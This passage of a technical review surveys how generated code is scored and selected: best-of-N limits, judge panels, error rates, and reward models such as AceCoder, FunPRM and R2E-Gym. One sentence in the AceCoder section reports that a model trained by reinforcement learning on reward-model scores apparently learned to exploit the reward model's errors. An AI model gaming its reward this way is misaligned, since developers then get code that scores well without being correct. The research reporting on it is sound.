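Best-of-N returns the patch with the highest score, so it needs no threshold and has the advantage of always returning something. On the SWE-bench attempts, it beat every fixed threshold that Iyengar tried, by 4.4 points with 16 attempts. Its success rate also has a ceiling, but a different part of the score range determines it.

The more candidates a system draws, the closer the winning score gets to the top of the range. Iyengar proves that the success rate approaches the fraction of candidates in the highest score band that are correct. How well the scorer separates correct from incorrect candidates below that band no longer matters. Here are made-up scores for 1,000 candidates, 200 of them correct.

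| Score | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or higher | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.80 to 0.99 | 150 | 50 | 75% |
| Below 0.80 | 40 | 740 | 5% |

A random pick among candidates that score at least 0.80 is correct 73% of the time. For best-of-N, let $R_b$ be the share of all candidates in band $b$ or lower, and $c_b$ the share of band $b$ that is correct. The winner falls in band $b$ with probability $R_b^N - R_{b-1}^N$, so the success rate is

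$$P_N = \sum_b \left(R_b^N - R_{b-1}^N\right) c_b$$

With ten candidates, the winner usually comes from the middle band, and success is 65%. With a hundred, it usually comes from the top band, and success falls to 53%, close to the limit of 50%.

In practice, the top of the score range can be more or less reliable than the rest. Iyengar compared LLM judges with Weaver, which combines the outputs of many scorers into one score. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86 to 93% of the time, depending on the number of candidates, compared with about 81% for answers selected by LLM judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right only about 43% of the time, worse than filtering with a single judge call.

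Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that best-of-N and sampling until a candidate passes a threshold approach the same limit as the budget grows and the threshold rises. What decides the limit is the ratio $t/f$ at the very strictest thresholds. AUC, by contrast, describes the whole score range. It fully determines the gain from a second candidate on a given task, which is

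$$p(1-p)(2\,\text{AUC}-1)$$

but says little about the gain from a thousand.

For the same reason, results with a few candidates do not reliably predict results with many. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for any best-of-N curve over small numbers of candidates, success could still end up near 0% or near 100%, depending on the scorer. The effect was milder in their experiments. On one grade-school mathematics question, several scorers gave almost identical results with up to three candidates and then diverged. Across the whole test set, a 4-billion-parameter scorer matched a 32-billion-parameter one at small budgets but fell behind at larger ones.

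### Asking several judges

If one judge accepts too many wrong programs, taking a majority vote of several judges works well when their errors are independent. But when one judge accepts a wrong program, the others often accept it too.

Suppose six of eight judges accept a wrong answer. One call to a randomly chosen judge accepts it 75% of the time, and a majority of nine such calls accepts it 95% of the time. If only two of the eight accept it, the vote lowers the chance of acceptance from 25% to 5%. Voting strengthens whichever verdict most judges give, whether the answer is correct or wrong. The ceiling depends on $t/f$, so extra calls lower it exactly when they increase false acceptance by a larger factor than true acceptance.

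Iyengar checked this with eight LLM judges and answers written by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

| | Wrong answers accepted, 9 calls relative to 1 | Correct answers accepted, 9 calls relative to 1 | Average ceiling with 1 call | Average ceiling with 9 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1.05 times | 1.03 times | 71.8% | 71.7% |
| GPQA | 0.75 times | 1.07 times | 56.9% | 63.8% |

On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges, and the extra calls changed the success rate by no more than 0.3 points. On GPQA, the extra calls raised the success rate by 1.2 points with 4 candidates and 4.8 points with 64. The extra calls can therefore help or make little difference, but these results don't show which to expect on code, because both benchmarks consist of questions with a single right answer.

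Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the effective number of independent votes is

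$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a hypothetical panel with independent errors.

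This is consistent with the gain on GPQA, because Iyengar compared the panel with a judge picked at random, while Kohli compared it with the best judge. A vote can beat the average member without beating the best one. On two other sets of language questions, Kohli's panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Someone who knows which judge is best for the task may gain nothing from adding others.

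### Two measures called the false positive rate

Papers on scorers use "false positive rate" to mean either the share of wrong programs that the scorer accepts, $f$, or the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is one minus the precision. The two can move in opposite directions when the generating model improves.

The HumanEval figures of 1.5% for Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o are values of $f$. Suppose, in round numbers, that the weak model gets 10% of its programs right and the strong one 90%, and that the tests accept every correct program. For 1,000 programs from each model, the results would be as follows.

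| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs, all accepted | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong programs | 900 | 100 |
| Wrong programs accepted | about 14 | 31 |
| Share of wrong programs accepted | 1.5% | 31% |
| Share of accepted programs that are wrong | 12% | 3% |

Stroebl and colleagues found that the share of accepted programs that are wrong falls as models improve. Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that are accepted rises as models improve, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across 17 models. Iyengar describes this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' result, but the two papers measured different things, so both findings can be true.

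Judges also miss more of a strong model's errors than a weak model's. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 models both to answer questions and to judge answers in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, which a judge can detect, while a strong model's wrong answer may follow consistently from a single early mistake.

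For reward models, part of the problem is the threshold. Iyengar found that 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama than from its 8-billion-parameter version when the threshold was the same for both. When Iyengar instead set the threshold for each Llama so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did so. The larger Llama's answers had received higher scores, whether right or wrong. A team that changes its generating model should therefore set the threshold again, though pass-or-fail tests have no threshold to adjust.

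### Planning from a small pilot

SPLIT estimates the formula's inputs, $p$, $t$ and $f$, from a pilot, typically with 8 to 64 candidates for each of a set of tasks. Each candidate has the scorer's verdict and a separate label for whether it is correct. SPLIT then calculates the expected success of each way to use the budget and chooses the best. The options include more candidates, a different mix of models and more judge calls.

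On tasks outside the pilot, SPLIT's choices fell 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points short of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule that Iyengar tried lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. For example, always using the strongest model lost 12 points on MATH, because small budgets did not cover even one sample from it. SPLIT's advantage was smaller with real tests. On CodeContests, with the public tests as the scorer, always using the strongest model lost 0.94 points and SPLIT lost 0.62, a difference that was not statistically significant.

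The estimates have to account for differences in a scorer's error rates between easy and hard tasks. Zhou and colleagues found that judges reject more correct answers on hard problems, often because they work out their own answer first and get it wrong. When Iyengar used a single pair of error rates for all GPQA questions, the predicted gain from nine judge calls with 64 candidates was 10.0 points. Using each question's own rates from the pilot lowered the prediction to 4.6 points, close to the actual 4.8.

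Iyengar also tested how well SPLIT predicts success with many more candidates than the pilot contained. The comparison method fitted a power law, the kind of curve Brown and colleagues used for coverage, to the pilot results and extrapolated it. The table gives each method's average error in percentage points.

| What the method predicts | SPLIT | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| Success with a simulated scorer, MATH and CodeContests | 1.9 | 7.6 |
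| Success with score thresholds, SWE-bench Verified | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Success with public tests, CodeContests | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Coverage, MATH and CodeContests | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Success when returning the highest score, SWE-bench Verified | 3.3 | 1.6 |

The power law predicts poorly where false acceptances make success level off, because the fitted curve keeps rising. It does better on coverage, which has no such ceiling, and on best-of-N. For best-of-N, SPLIT has to estimate how many correct and wrong patches get the very highest scores, where a pilot has few examples. Changing only the assumed shape of the top end of the score range moved a prediction from about 5 points too high to about 7 points too low.

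Large forecast errors can do little harm to SPLIT's choices, because an error that affects every option equally leaves their order unchanged. On MATH, the largest forecast error averaged 11.1 points, but the options SPLIT chose were only 0.54 points worse than the best. Pilot data from unrepresentative models is a bigger problem. When Iyengar used the 16 oldest of 175 SWE-bench systems to predict the coverage of the rest, the forecasts from every method were far too low, because the later systems were much stronger.

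## Reward models for short programs: AlphaCode 2, AceCoder and FunPRM

The error rates that Iyengar's formula uses as inputs depend on how developers build the scorer. For short programs, developers usually run thousands of generated programs on tests and train a model to predict the results. The model can then score new programs that have no tests.

### Contest systems

Programming contests created an early need for such scorers, because each entrant gets a limited number of submissions. Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a system that wrote up to a million programs per problem and submitted at most ten. It narrowed them down in four stages:

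1. Several fine-tuned versions of the language model Gemini Pro write programs in C++, with a random temperature for each program.
2. The system runs every program on the example tests in the problem statement and discards those that fail. About 5% survive, or 50,000 per problem.
3. Another model writes new test inputs, and the system groups programs that give the same outputs. It keeps the ten largest groups.
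4. A scoring model, also a fine-tuned Gemini Pro, gives each remaining program a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be correct. The system submits the best-scoring program from each group.

Programs in the same group behave alike on the generated inputs, so the scoring model's choice among them matters only if they differ on other inputs. The model also cannot select a correct program whose group is too small to make the top ten.

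AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 problems from the contest site Codeforces, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode, and ranked above an estimated 85% of human entrants. It matched the original's million-sample result with only about 100 samples per problem. Google DeepMind credits Gemini with improving both the programs and the scoring, but reports no run without the scoring model, so the scoring model's share of the gain is unknown.

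OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives a better idea of what selection contributes. OpenAI entered its o1-ioi system in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), where each problem consists of subtasks and contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask and grouped them by their outputs on 256 generated inputs. It ranked the groups using a learned scoring function, with penalties for failing the public tests, for errors on the generated inputs, and for groups it had already submitted from. OpenAI tuned the penalties on problems from earlier olympiads.

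The system scored 213 points out of 600, while random submissions would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the system scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold, so selection achieved a little over a quarter of the possible gain from 156 to 362. On Codeforces, most of the improvement came from rejecting programs that failed the public tests, which raised the system's rating from 1807 to 2092. The rest of the selection strategy, including the learned score, raised it to 2214.

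OpenAI's next model, o3, did better on the same olympiad problems with a very simple selection method. It wrote 1,024 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to produce, which scored 396 points. While working on a problem, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, ran both on small inputs, and compared the outputs. This catches many errors before a program enters the candidate pool. o3 was also a stronger model with more recent training data, so the comparison does not show how much a learned scorer would have added.

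Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, still selected programs by grouping and ranking them, which brought the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad. Newer systems use the contest's own judge more. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the model writes 40 candidates per round, for up to 50 rounds on each subtask, and the prompt includes the official verdicts on earlier submissions.

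AI systems outscored the top human contestants at two programming contests in 2026. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports a score of 535.4 out of 600 at the 2026 olympiad, under the same time and submission limits as the contestants. The top human scored 498.27. The method, GenCorrect, repeatedly generates, evaluates and refines varied solutions. On the 2025 problems, specialised training raised a smaller model's score from 130 to 291, and GenCorrect then produced a larger gain, from 291 to 468. An OpenAI system also solved all five problems in the algorithm division of the 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals, beating every human finalist (The Decoder, *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*). A year earlier, a human had narrowly beaten an OpenAI model in the event's other division (Understanding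 AI, *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*).

Researchers have kept working on scorers that only read the code because someone who asks for a function at work has no contest judge to run hidden tests and report the result.

### Learning a score from test results

Developers take many requests that have tests, generate several programs for each, and record which programs pass. They then train the reward model to reduce a loss, which measures how badly its score $R$ for each program fits these results.

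One option is to train a classifier. The function $\sigma(R) = 1/(1+e^{-R})$ turns the score into a probability that the program is correct, and the loss for one program is

$$-\log \sigma(R) \ \text{ if it passes}, \qquad -\log\left(1-\sigma(R)\right) \ \text{ if it fails}$$

The other option is the pairwise or Bradley-Terry loss, which takes its name from a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. It uses a better and a worse program for the same request:

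$$-\log \sigma\left(R_{\text{better}} - R_{\text{worse}}\right)$$

Candidate A correctly returns the second-largest distinct number, but candidate C doesn't remove duplicates. The table shows both losses for three made-up pairs of scores.

| Score of A (correct) | Score of C (wrong) | Classifier loss, both programs | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.44 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
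| 12 | 10 | 10.00 | 0.13 |

In the first row, C wrongly scores higher, and both losses are large. In the second row, the order is right and both losses are smaller. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the pairwise loss unchanged, because it depends only on the difference between them. But the classifier loss becomes very large, because a score of 10 means the classifier is nearly certain that C is correct.

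A pairwise model can therefore rank candidates well, but its scores are not calibrated. The classifier's weakness is that it can reduce its loss by learning which requests are hard and giving every program for them a low score, which doesn't help to choose among candidates for the same request. Doing this does not reduce the pairwise loss.

### AceCoder

Both methods need many requests with tests, but most public collections of code have no tests. In *ACECODER*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had language models write the tests. They took 124,000 Python examples from existing datasets and gave each one to GPT-4o-mini, which rewrote it as a clear programming question and wrote about 20 tests based on its understanding of the question.

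Many of these tests were wrong. The researchers had a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, write one program per question, and they deleted every test that this program failed. They then dropped questions with fewer than five remaining tests, leaving 87,149 questions with about 16 tests each. This filter makes the tests for a question consistent with one another, but not necessarily correct. If the stronger model had written C for the second-largest question, the filter would have deleted the correct test [5, 5, 3] → 3.

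Zeng and colleagues then sampled 16 programs per question from the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder and built pairs for the Bradley-Terry loss. With $s$ for the share of tests passed, two programs form a pair if

$$s_{\text{better}} > 0.8, \qquad s_{\text{better}} > s_{\text{worse}} + 0.4, \qquad s_{\text{worse}} > 0$$

AceCoder required a wide gap in pass rate between the two programs in a pair because a small difference may not mean that one is more correct. It excluded programs that passed no tests because these often had only a small syntax error or a missing package.

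Suppose a question has 20 tests and five programs pass 20, 17, 13, 5 and 0 of them. Only two pairs meet the rule, 20 against 5 and 17 against 5. The program that passes 13 never appears, and the one that passes 17 appears only as a good example, although it is wrong. A program that passes 60% or more of the tests can never be the bad example, so the bad examples don't include the near misses that are hardest to tell from correct programs. C passes every test in which the largest number is not repeated, so it would probably appear as a good example if it appeared at all.

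The rule produced about 300,000 pairs from 46,618 questions. Training the 7-billion-parameter reward model on them took a day on eight GPUs. Zeng and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter version and used both to pick the best of up to 64 programs from three generating models. The figures below are averages over nine sets of results from HumanEval, MBPP, BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench.

| Generating model | Average sample | One program at temperature 0 | Best of 64, 7B reward model | Best of 64, 32B reward model | Coverage with 64 |
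|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.4% | 24.8% | 38.6% | 41.7% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.4% | 40.9% | 49.3% | 49.8% | 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 51.0% | 55.2% | 57.8% | 59.2% | 78.9% |

The second column is the fairer baseline because sampling at a high temperature lowers the quality of the average program, and a reward model has to make up that loss before it adds anything. Zeng and colleagues count a reward model as effective only if it beats a single program generated at temperature 0. Compared with that baseline, the 7-billion-parameter version raised Mistral's score by 13.8 points but Qwen's by only 2.6, and it slightly lowered Qwen's score on HumanEval.

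The 7-billion-parameter reward model achieved 43% of the possible gain over the average sample for Mistral, 36% for Llama and 24% for Qwen. It did worst on Qwen even though it had trained on Qwen's programs and so was familiar with that kind of code. A likely reason is that a better model's mistakes are harder to spot, as Zhou and colleagues found for LLM judges. Adding more candidates also stopped helping early. Qwen's average score was 57.6% with 16 candidates and 57.8% with 64, while Llama's score on MBPP fell from 76.5% to 74.6%.

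General-purpose reward models did much worse than the AceCoder model. When three that ranked highly on a general leaderboard each picked the best of 16 Llama programs, they averaged 37.3%, 41.1% and 42.5%. The AceCoder model averaged 47.7%, and generating one program at temperature 0 averaged 40.9%. The training data accounts for only part of the gap. A reward model apparently also has to start from a model that is already good at code, because the average fell to 41.6% when Zeng and colleagues trained one on the same questions but started from Llama instead of Qwen2.5-Coder. Removing the test filter lowered the average less, to 45.2%.

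The researchers also used the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains the generating model to write programs that score well. This raised the untuned Qwen2.5-Coder's average from 44.4% to 49.1%. Rewarding the model for passing the tests instead raised it to 52.3%. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the model trained on the scores had learned to exploit errors in the reward model.

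### How often small rankers are wrong

Best-of-N results show whether a scorer helps, but not which mistakes it makes. Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) measured those mistakes directly in *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge*. They trained four models with at most 4 billion parameters to read a Java task and a candidate program, then output a single token, 1 for correct or 0 for wrong. The training set had 19,484 programs generated by five small models. The test set had 5,641 programs for 145 other tasks, and about 70% of those programs were wrong.

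They first cleaned the benchmarks, because faulty tasks would have given the rankers wrong training labels. In CoderEval, the reference solution failed its own tests on 20 of 230 tasks. On another 26, a function with an empty body or a single line such as `return null` passed.

The paper reports agreement with the tests as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The approximate figures in the table are calculated from the paper's other results and the 70% share of wrong programs. The last column is the precision ceiling from Iyengar's formula when 30% of candidates are correct.

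| Scorer | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Kappa | Precision ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B, prompted only | 36% | 22% | 0.35 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, prompted only | 23% | 16% | 0.54 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B, trained | about 13% | about 29% | 0.57 | about 69% |
| Llama-3.2 3B, trained | 8% | about 50% | 0.46 | about 73% |

Training made the small models much stricter. Llama's acceptance rate for wrong programs fell from 48% to 8%, but Llama also came to reject about half of the correct ones. It has a lower kappa than GPT-4.1-mini but a higher precision ceiling, so Llama is better suited to a large search and GPT-4.1-mini to cases with only one or two candidates.

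Crupi and colleagues examined 223 of the 528 wrong programs that the trained Qwen model accepted. The undetected error was a flaw in the algorithm in 60% of them, a missing null check in 11%, and a wrong assignment in 6%. The probability that a ranker assigned to its own verdict helped identify unreliable verdicts. When Llama assigned a probability of at least 0.9, over 80% of the programs it accepted were correct, but a quarter of its verdicts had lower probabilities.

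The researchers chose among ten candidates by combining each verdict and its confidence into one score, so that a confident "correct" ranks first and a confident "wrong" last. The table compares the trained Qwen ranker with two other selectors and with a single attempt by a larger model from the same family. RankEF is a 2024 ranker that also learns from the error messages of failing programs.

| Generating model | One attempt | Highest log-probability of 10 | RankEF's choice of 10 | Trained Qwen's choice of 10 | Larger model, one attempt |
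|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 32.6% | 33.6% | 36.6% | 44.7% | 42.9% (33B) |
| OpenCoder 1.5B | 36.2% | 40.1% | 43.2% | 47.3% | 42.4% (8B) |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 36.1% | 39.7% | 45.2% | 52.1% | 48.7% (32B) |
| Phi-4 mini | 20.0% | 22.1% | 33.1% | 40.6% | 31.6% (15B) |
| Gemma-3 4B | 41.9% | 43.3% | 43.0% | 47.2% | 54.3% (27B) |

The small model with a ranker beat the large model in four of the five families, though the difference for DeepSeek was not statistically significant. The exception was Gemma, which tended to write the same program repeatedly, leaving the ranker little to choose from. Adding a second and third ranker did not help much, and when Qwen generated the programs, a second ranker lowered the result from 52.1% to 49.5%. Including error messages in the training data made no significant difference either.

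Generating ten programs with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and judging them took 19.7 seconds on a consumer graphics card, while generating one with the 32-billion-parameter version took 6.7 seconds on a far more expensive card. The experiment favoured the rankers, because they were trained on programs that the same five models wrote for tasks from the same benchmarks.

### Scoring a program function by function

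A process reward model scores a solution after each step, so it can show where a program goes wrong, unlike a single score for the whole program. This has worked well in mathematics, where written solutions already consist of steps, but code has no obvious division into steps. Earlier systems treated every line as a step, which can mean hundreds of steps for one program, and it is often hard to judge from a single line whether the program will work.

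Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *FunPRM*, treat each function as a step. Their prompt asks the generating model to put the main function first, move separate operations into helper functions, and begin each function with a short description of what it does. The reward model reads the main function, then the main function with the first helper, and so on. Each time, it estimates the probability that the code so far is correct. A program with $T$ functions gets the average:

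$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the program up to the end of function $t$. The candidate with the highest average wins.

Training such a model requires a label for every partial program, but tests cannot run on an unfinished program. The usual solution is to have a language model complete the partial program several times and use the share of completions that pass the tests as the label. If 6 of the 8 programs completed from a main function pass the tests, the function's label is 0.75.

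These labels are noisy. If the true chance of success from a main function is 0.5, a label based on eight completions will be 0.25 or lower 14% of the time and 0.75 or higher another 14%. The label also depends on the model that writes the completions. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B to complete programs begun by several models, including the stronger o4-mini, so a sound plan may get a low label because Qwen can't implement it.

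Complete programs have much more reliable labels, because the tests can run on them. FunPRM uses these to correct the labels of the partial ones. It stores an adjustable correction for each partial program and repeats three operations:

1. Update the reward model slightly, using the current labels of the partial programs.
2. Check how well the updated model predicts the test results of complete programs.
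3. Change the corrections in the direction that would have made those predictions better, keeping every label between 0 and 1.

In symbols, let $\phi$ be the reward model's parameters, $\theta$ the corrections, $\eta$ the size of the update, $L_{\text{part}}$ the error on partial programs and $L_{\text{full}}$ the error on complete ones. The corrections solve

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{full}}(\hat\phi), \qquad \hat\phi = \phi - \eta \nabla_\phi L_{\text{part}}(\phi, \theta)$$

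Suppose a good main function got a label of 0.25 through bad luck. Training on that label lowers the model's scores for similar code, including complete programs that pass their tests. The model's predictions for those programs get worse, so the correction raises the label. The method only favours labels that help the model predict whether complete programs pass, and it never checks a partial program directly.

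Zhang and colleagues had five models write eight candidates per problem and compared FunPRM with two other reward models. These were an outcome reward model, which scores only the finished program and was trained on the same problems as FunPRM, and Skywork-PRM, a process reward model for mathematics and code. The results below are for LiveCodeBench, with 131 recent problems for o4-mini and 454 for the other four models.

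| Generating model | No selection | Outcome reward model | Skywork-PRM | FunPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (high effort) | 77.1% | 79.4% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 33.1% | 35.4% | 33.9% | 36.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5% | 28.4% | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 18.0% | 18.7% | 19.4% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 16.9% | 18.0% | 18.7% | 19.6% |

FunPRM comes first in every row, and it also came first overall with the four weaker models on BigCodeBench. This consistency is better evidence than the size of any one gain. With o4-mini, FunPRM solved 106 problems and the outcome reward model solved 104. The tests of the method's two parts are even less informative, since removing either the prompt for separate functions or the label correction lowered the total by only one problem, to 105.

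The function prompt changes the programs as well as how the reward model scores them. Three computer science researchers found FunPRM's programs more readable than the base model's, and code that is easier for people to read may also be easier to score. The experiment that removes the prompt removes both the clearer code and the separate steps, so it can't show which one helps. Some hard problems need only one function, so FunPRM has a single step to score and works like an outcome reward model.

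The simplest alternative was to return the program the generating model was most confident in. This did worse than no selection for three of the four weaker models. For decompilation, however, Mächtle and colleagues found that a model's own probabilities were among the best ways to select a program without running the candidates.

### Security as well as correctness

A program can pass all its functional tests and still be unsafe. For example, a function that opens a file by name may work correctly but let an attacker read private files by entering a name that starts with `../`. *SecCodePRM* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2026) trained a process reward model to detect such flaws, treating each block of code between blank lines as a step.

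Many of the labels come from pairs of programs, one with a known vulnerability and one with the fix. Blocks that differ between the two are labeled vulnerable in the unfixed program, and everything in the fixed program is labeled secure. The researchers left out two large datasets in which vulnerable examples were up to three times as long as secure ones, because a model could have learned to judge by length alone.

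The step scores $r_i$ run from −1 for vulnerable to 1 for secure. A simple average would be a poor summary, since one flaw is enough to make a program unsafe. Yu and colleagues therefore give low scores more weight:

$$R = \sum_i w_i r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}$$

Suppose three blocks score 0.9, 0.9 and −0.8. Their plain average is 0.33, which looks fairly safe, but the weighted score with $\tau$ at 0.5 is −0.69. One broken helper function likewise makes a whole program incorrect, but FunPRM uses the plain average.

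On CWEval, a benchmark that requires programs to be both working and secure, choosing programs by SecCodePRM's score raised the share that worked by 11.1% and the share that were both working and secure by 13.0%. Part of this gain does not depend on security training, since QwenPRM, a general process reward model, also beat the baseline by a wide margin. On LiveCodeBench, which tests only whether programs work, selecting for security did not reduce the share of working programs compared with selecting by the generating model's own probabilities. With a 32-billion-parameter generating model, SecCodePRM's first choice was correct 55.2% of the time, compared with 53.2% for both QwenPRM and the model's own probabilities. With a 7-billion-parameter model, SecCodePRM reached 41.5%, behind QwenPRM's 43.4% but slightly ahead of the 40.5% for the model's own probabilities.

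## Tests and a reward model combined: R2E-Gym

AceCoder and FunPRM score short, standalone programs. A coding agent that repairs a real codebase produces much more to score, because it leaves both a patch and a trajectory, the full record of its thoughts, its commands and their outputs. In an example from Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a script that reproduced the reported bug, changed the source code, ran the script again and submitted a patch after 12 steps. It took more than 100 steps on some other issues.

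A codebase usually has regression tests, which show whether a patch breaks something that worked before. They rarely show whether the patch fixes the new problem, because the old code passed them too.

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared newly written tests, a reward model and a combination of the two on the same patches. R2E-Gym is a collection of more than 8,100 repair tasks for training agents, each with a runnable codebase. The researchers fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on 3,321 successful trajectories by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The resulting agent made 26 attempts at each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. A single attempt solved 34.4% of the issues, and 64.4% were solved by at least one of the 26.

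The best agents now score far higher. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists a top score of 97.0% on 1 September 2026. The benchmark has also become a weaker test of new models. Brand and Denain of the research group Epoch AI describe its tasks as simple bug fixes in familiar open-source projects, and say there is a high risk that models saw the fixes in training.

### The two scorers

The execution-based scorer uses a testing agent, another fine-tuned copy of the 32-billion-parameter model. The agent explores the codebase, looks at the existing tests and writes a script of ten new ones for the issue. A patch's score is the number of new tests it passes, or zero if it passes fewer regression tests than the best patch in the pool.

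The execution-free scorer is a 14-billion-parameter reward model. It reads the issue, the whole trajectory and the patch, and predicts the token YES or NO. Its score comes from the probabilities of the two tokens:

$$s_{\text{model}} = \frac{P(\text{YES})}{P(\text{YES}) + P(\text{NO})}$$

If YES has a probability of 0.6 and NO has 0.2, with the rest spread over other tokens, the score is 0.75. This turns an ordinary language model into a reward model without an extra output layer, and the scores rarely tie. The training set contained 5,700 trajectories, half of them successful. *SWE-RM* later examined how training data and calibration affect such models.

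| Selection method, 26 attempts | Issues solved | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | 34.4% | 0% |
| Reward model | 42.8% | 28% |
| New tests and regression tests | 43.7% | 31% |
| Both scorers combined | 51.0% | 55% |
| Perfect choice (coverage) | 64.4% | 100% |

With either scorer alone, results soon stopped improving as the number of attempts grew. Combining the scorers gained 16.6 points over a single attempt, nearly the sum of their separate gains (17.7). This suggests that the scorers help on largely different issues.

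### Adding the scores

The combination keeps only the $n$ patches that the reward model scores highest. For each of these, it adds the two scores:

$$s_{\text{combined}} = s_{\text{model}} + s_{\text{tests}}$$

Here is how that works on three invented patches, with $n = 2$. All three pass every regression test, and only Q is correct.

| Patch | Reward model's score | New tests passed | Combined score |
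|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 | 6 | 6.95 |
| Q | 0.71 | 7 | 7.71 |
| R | 0.12 | 8 | Removed |

The combination returns Q. The reward model alone would return P, perhaps because the agent wrote a confident summary, and the tests alone would return R, perhaps because one of them checks for the wrong behaviour.

The reward model's score is at most 1, so it cannot outweigh a difference of even one test. It affects the result only by removing low-scoring patches at the start and breaking ties at the end. If P also passed seven tests, it would have 7.95 points and beat Q.

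Jain and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed.

| What the reward model is combined with | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.8% |
| Regression tests | 47.4% |
| Regression tests and new tests by Agentless, which writes them without exploring the codebase | 48.8% |
| Regression tests and the testing agent's tests, without removing low-scoring patches first | 49.8% |
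| The full system | 51.0% |

More than half of the improvement over the reward model came from existing tests. The last step, from 49.8% to 51.0%, amounts to only six issues, so it is weak evidence that removing low-scoring patches first helps.

Generating more tests was also more cost-effective than generating more patches. Five extra repair attempts per issue raised the combined result from 47.6% to 48.4%, while five extra runs of the testing agent, which usually cost less, raised it to 49.3%.

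### Tests that tie or mislead

For most issues, fewer than 20% of the generated tests separated correct patches from wrong ones. A test counts toward this figure only if some correct patch passes it and every wrong patch fails it, or the other way round. A test that rejects nine of ten wrong patches doesn't count, even though it would help rank the patches. But many tests could not have helped at all. Some passed on the original code, so they did not reproduce the bug. Others failed even on the reference fix, mostly because the tests themselves had bugs.

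Jain and colleagues call a test toxic if some wrong patch passes it and no correct patch does. An example is the mistaken test [5, 5, 3] → 5 for the second-largest number. Toxic tests were rare overall but made up as much as 10% of the tests for some issues.

One generated script shows how a test can be misleading. An issue in Django, a Python framework for websites, asked for an error message that includes the invalid value a user has chosen. The script submits the nonexistent option 999 and checks whether "999" appears in the error message. But it also prints that the issue is resolved if no error occurs, so a patch that turned off validation would pass. Most of the script's test cases crashed and did not distinguish between the patches.

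Newer models still write tests that reject correct patches and accept wrong ones. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang et al., 2026) ran generated tests on 82,579 patches for 619 issues, using the official tests to decide which patches were correct. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests were more balanced, rejecting 74.1% of the wrong patches and accepting 76.5% of the correct ones. The best of 12 agent set-ups wrote tests that reproduced the bug and judged every patch correctly on only 9.2% of the issues. The study left out issues whose bugs were easy to reproduce, so these figures describe a hard set.

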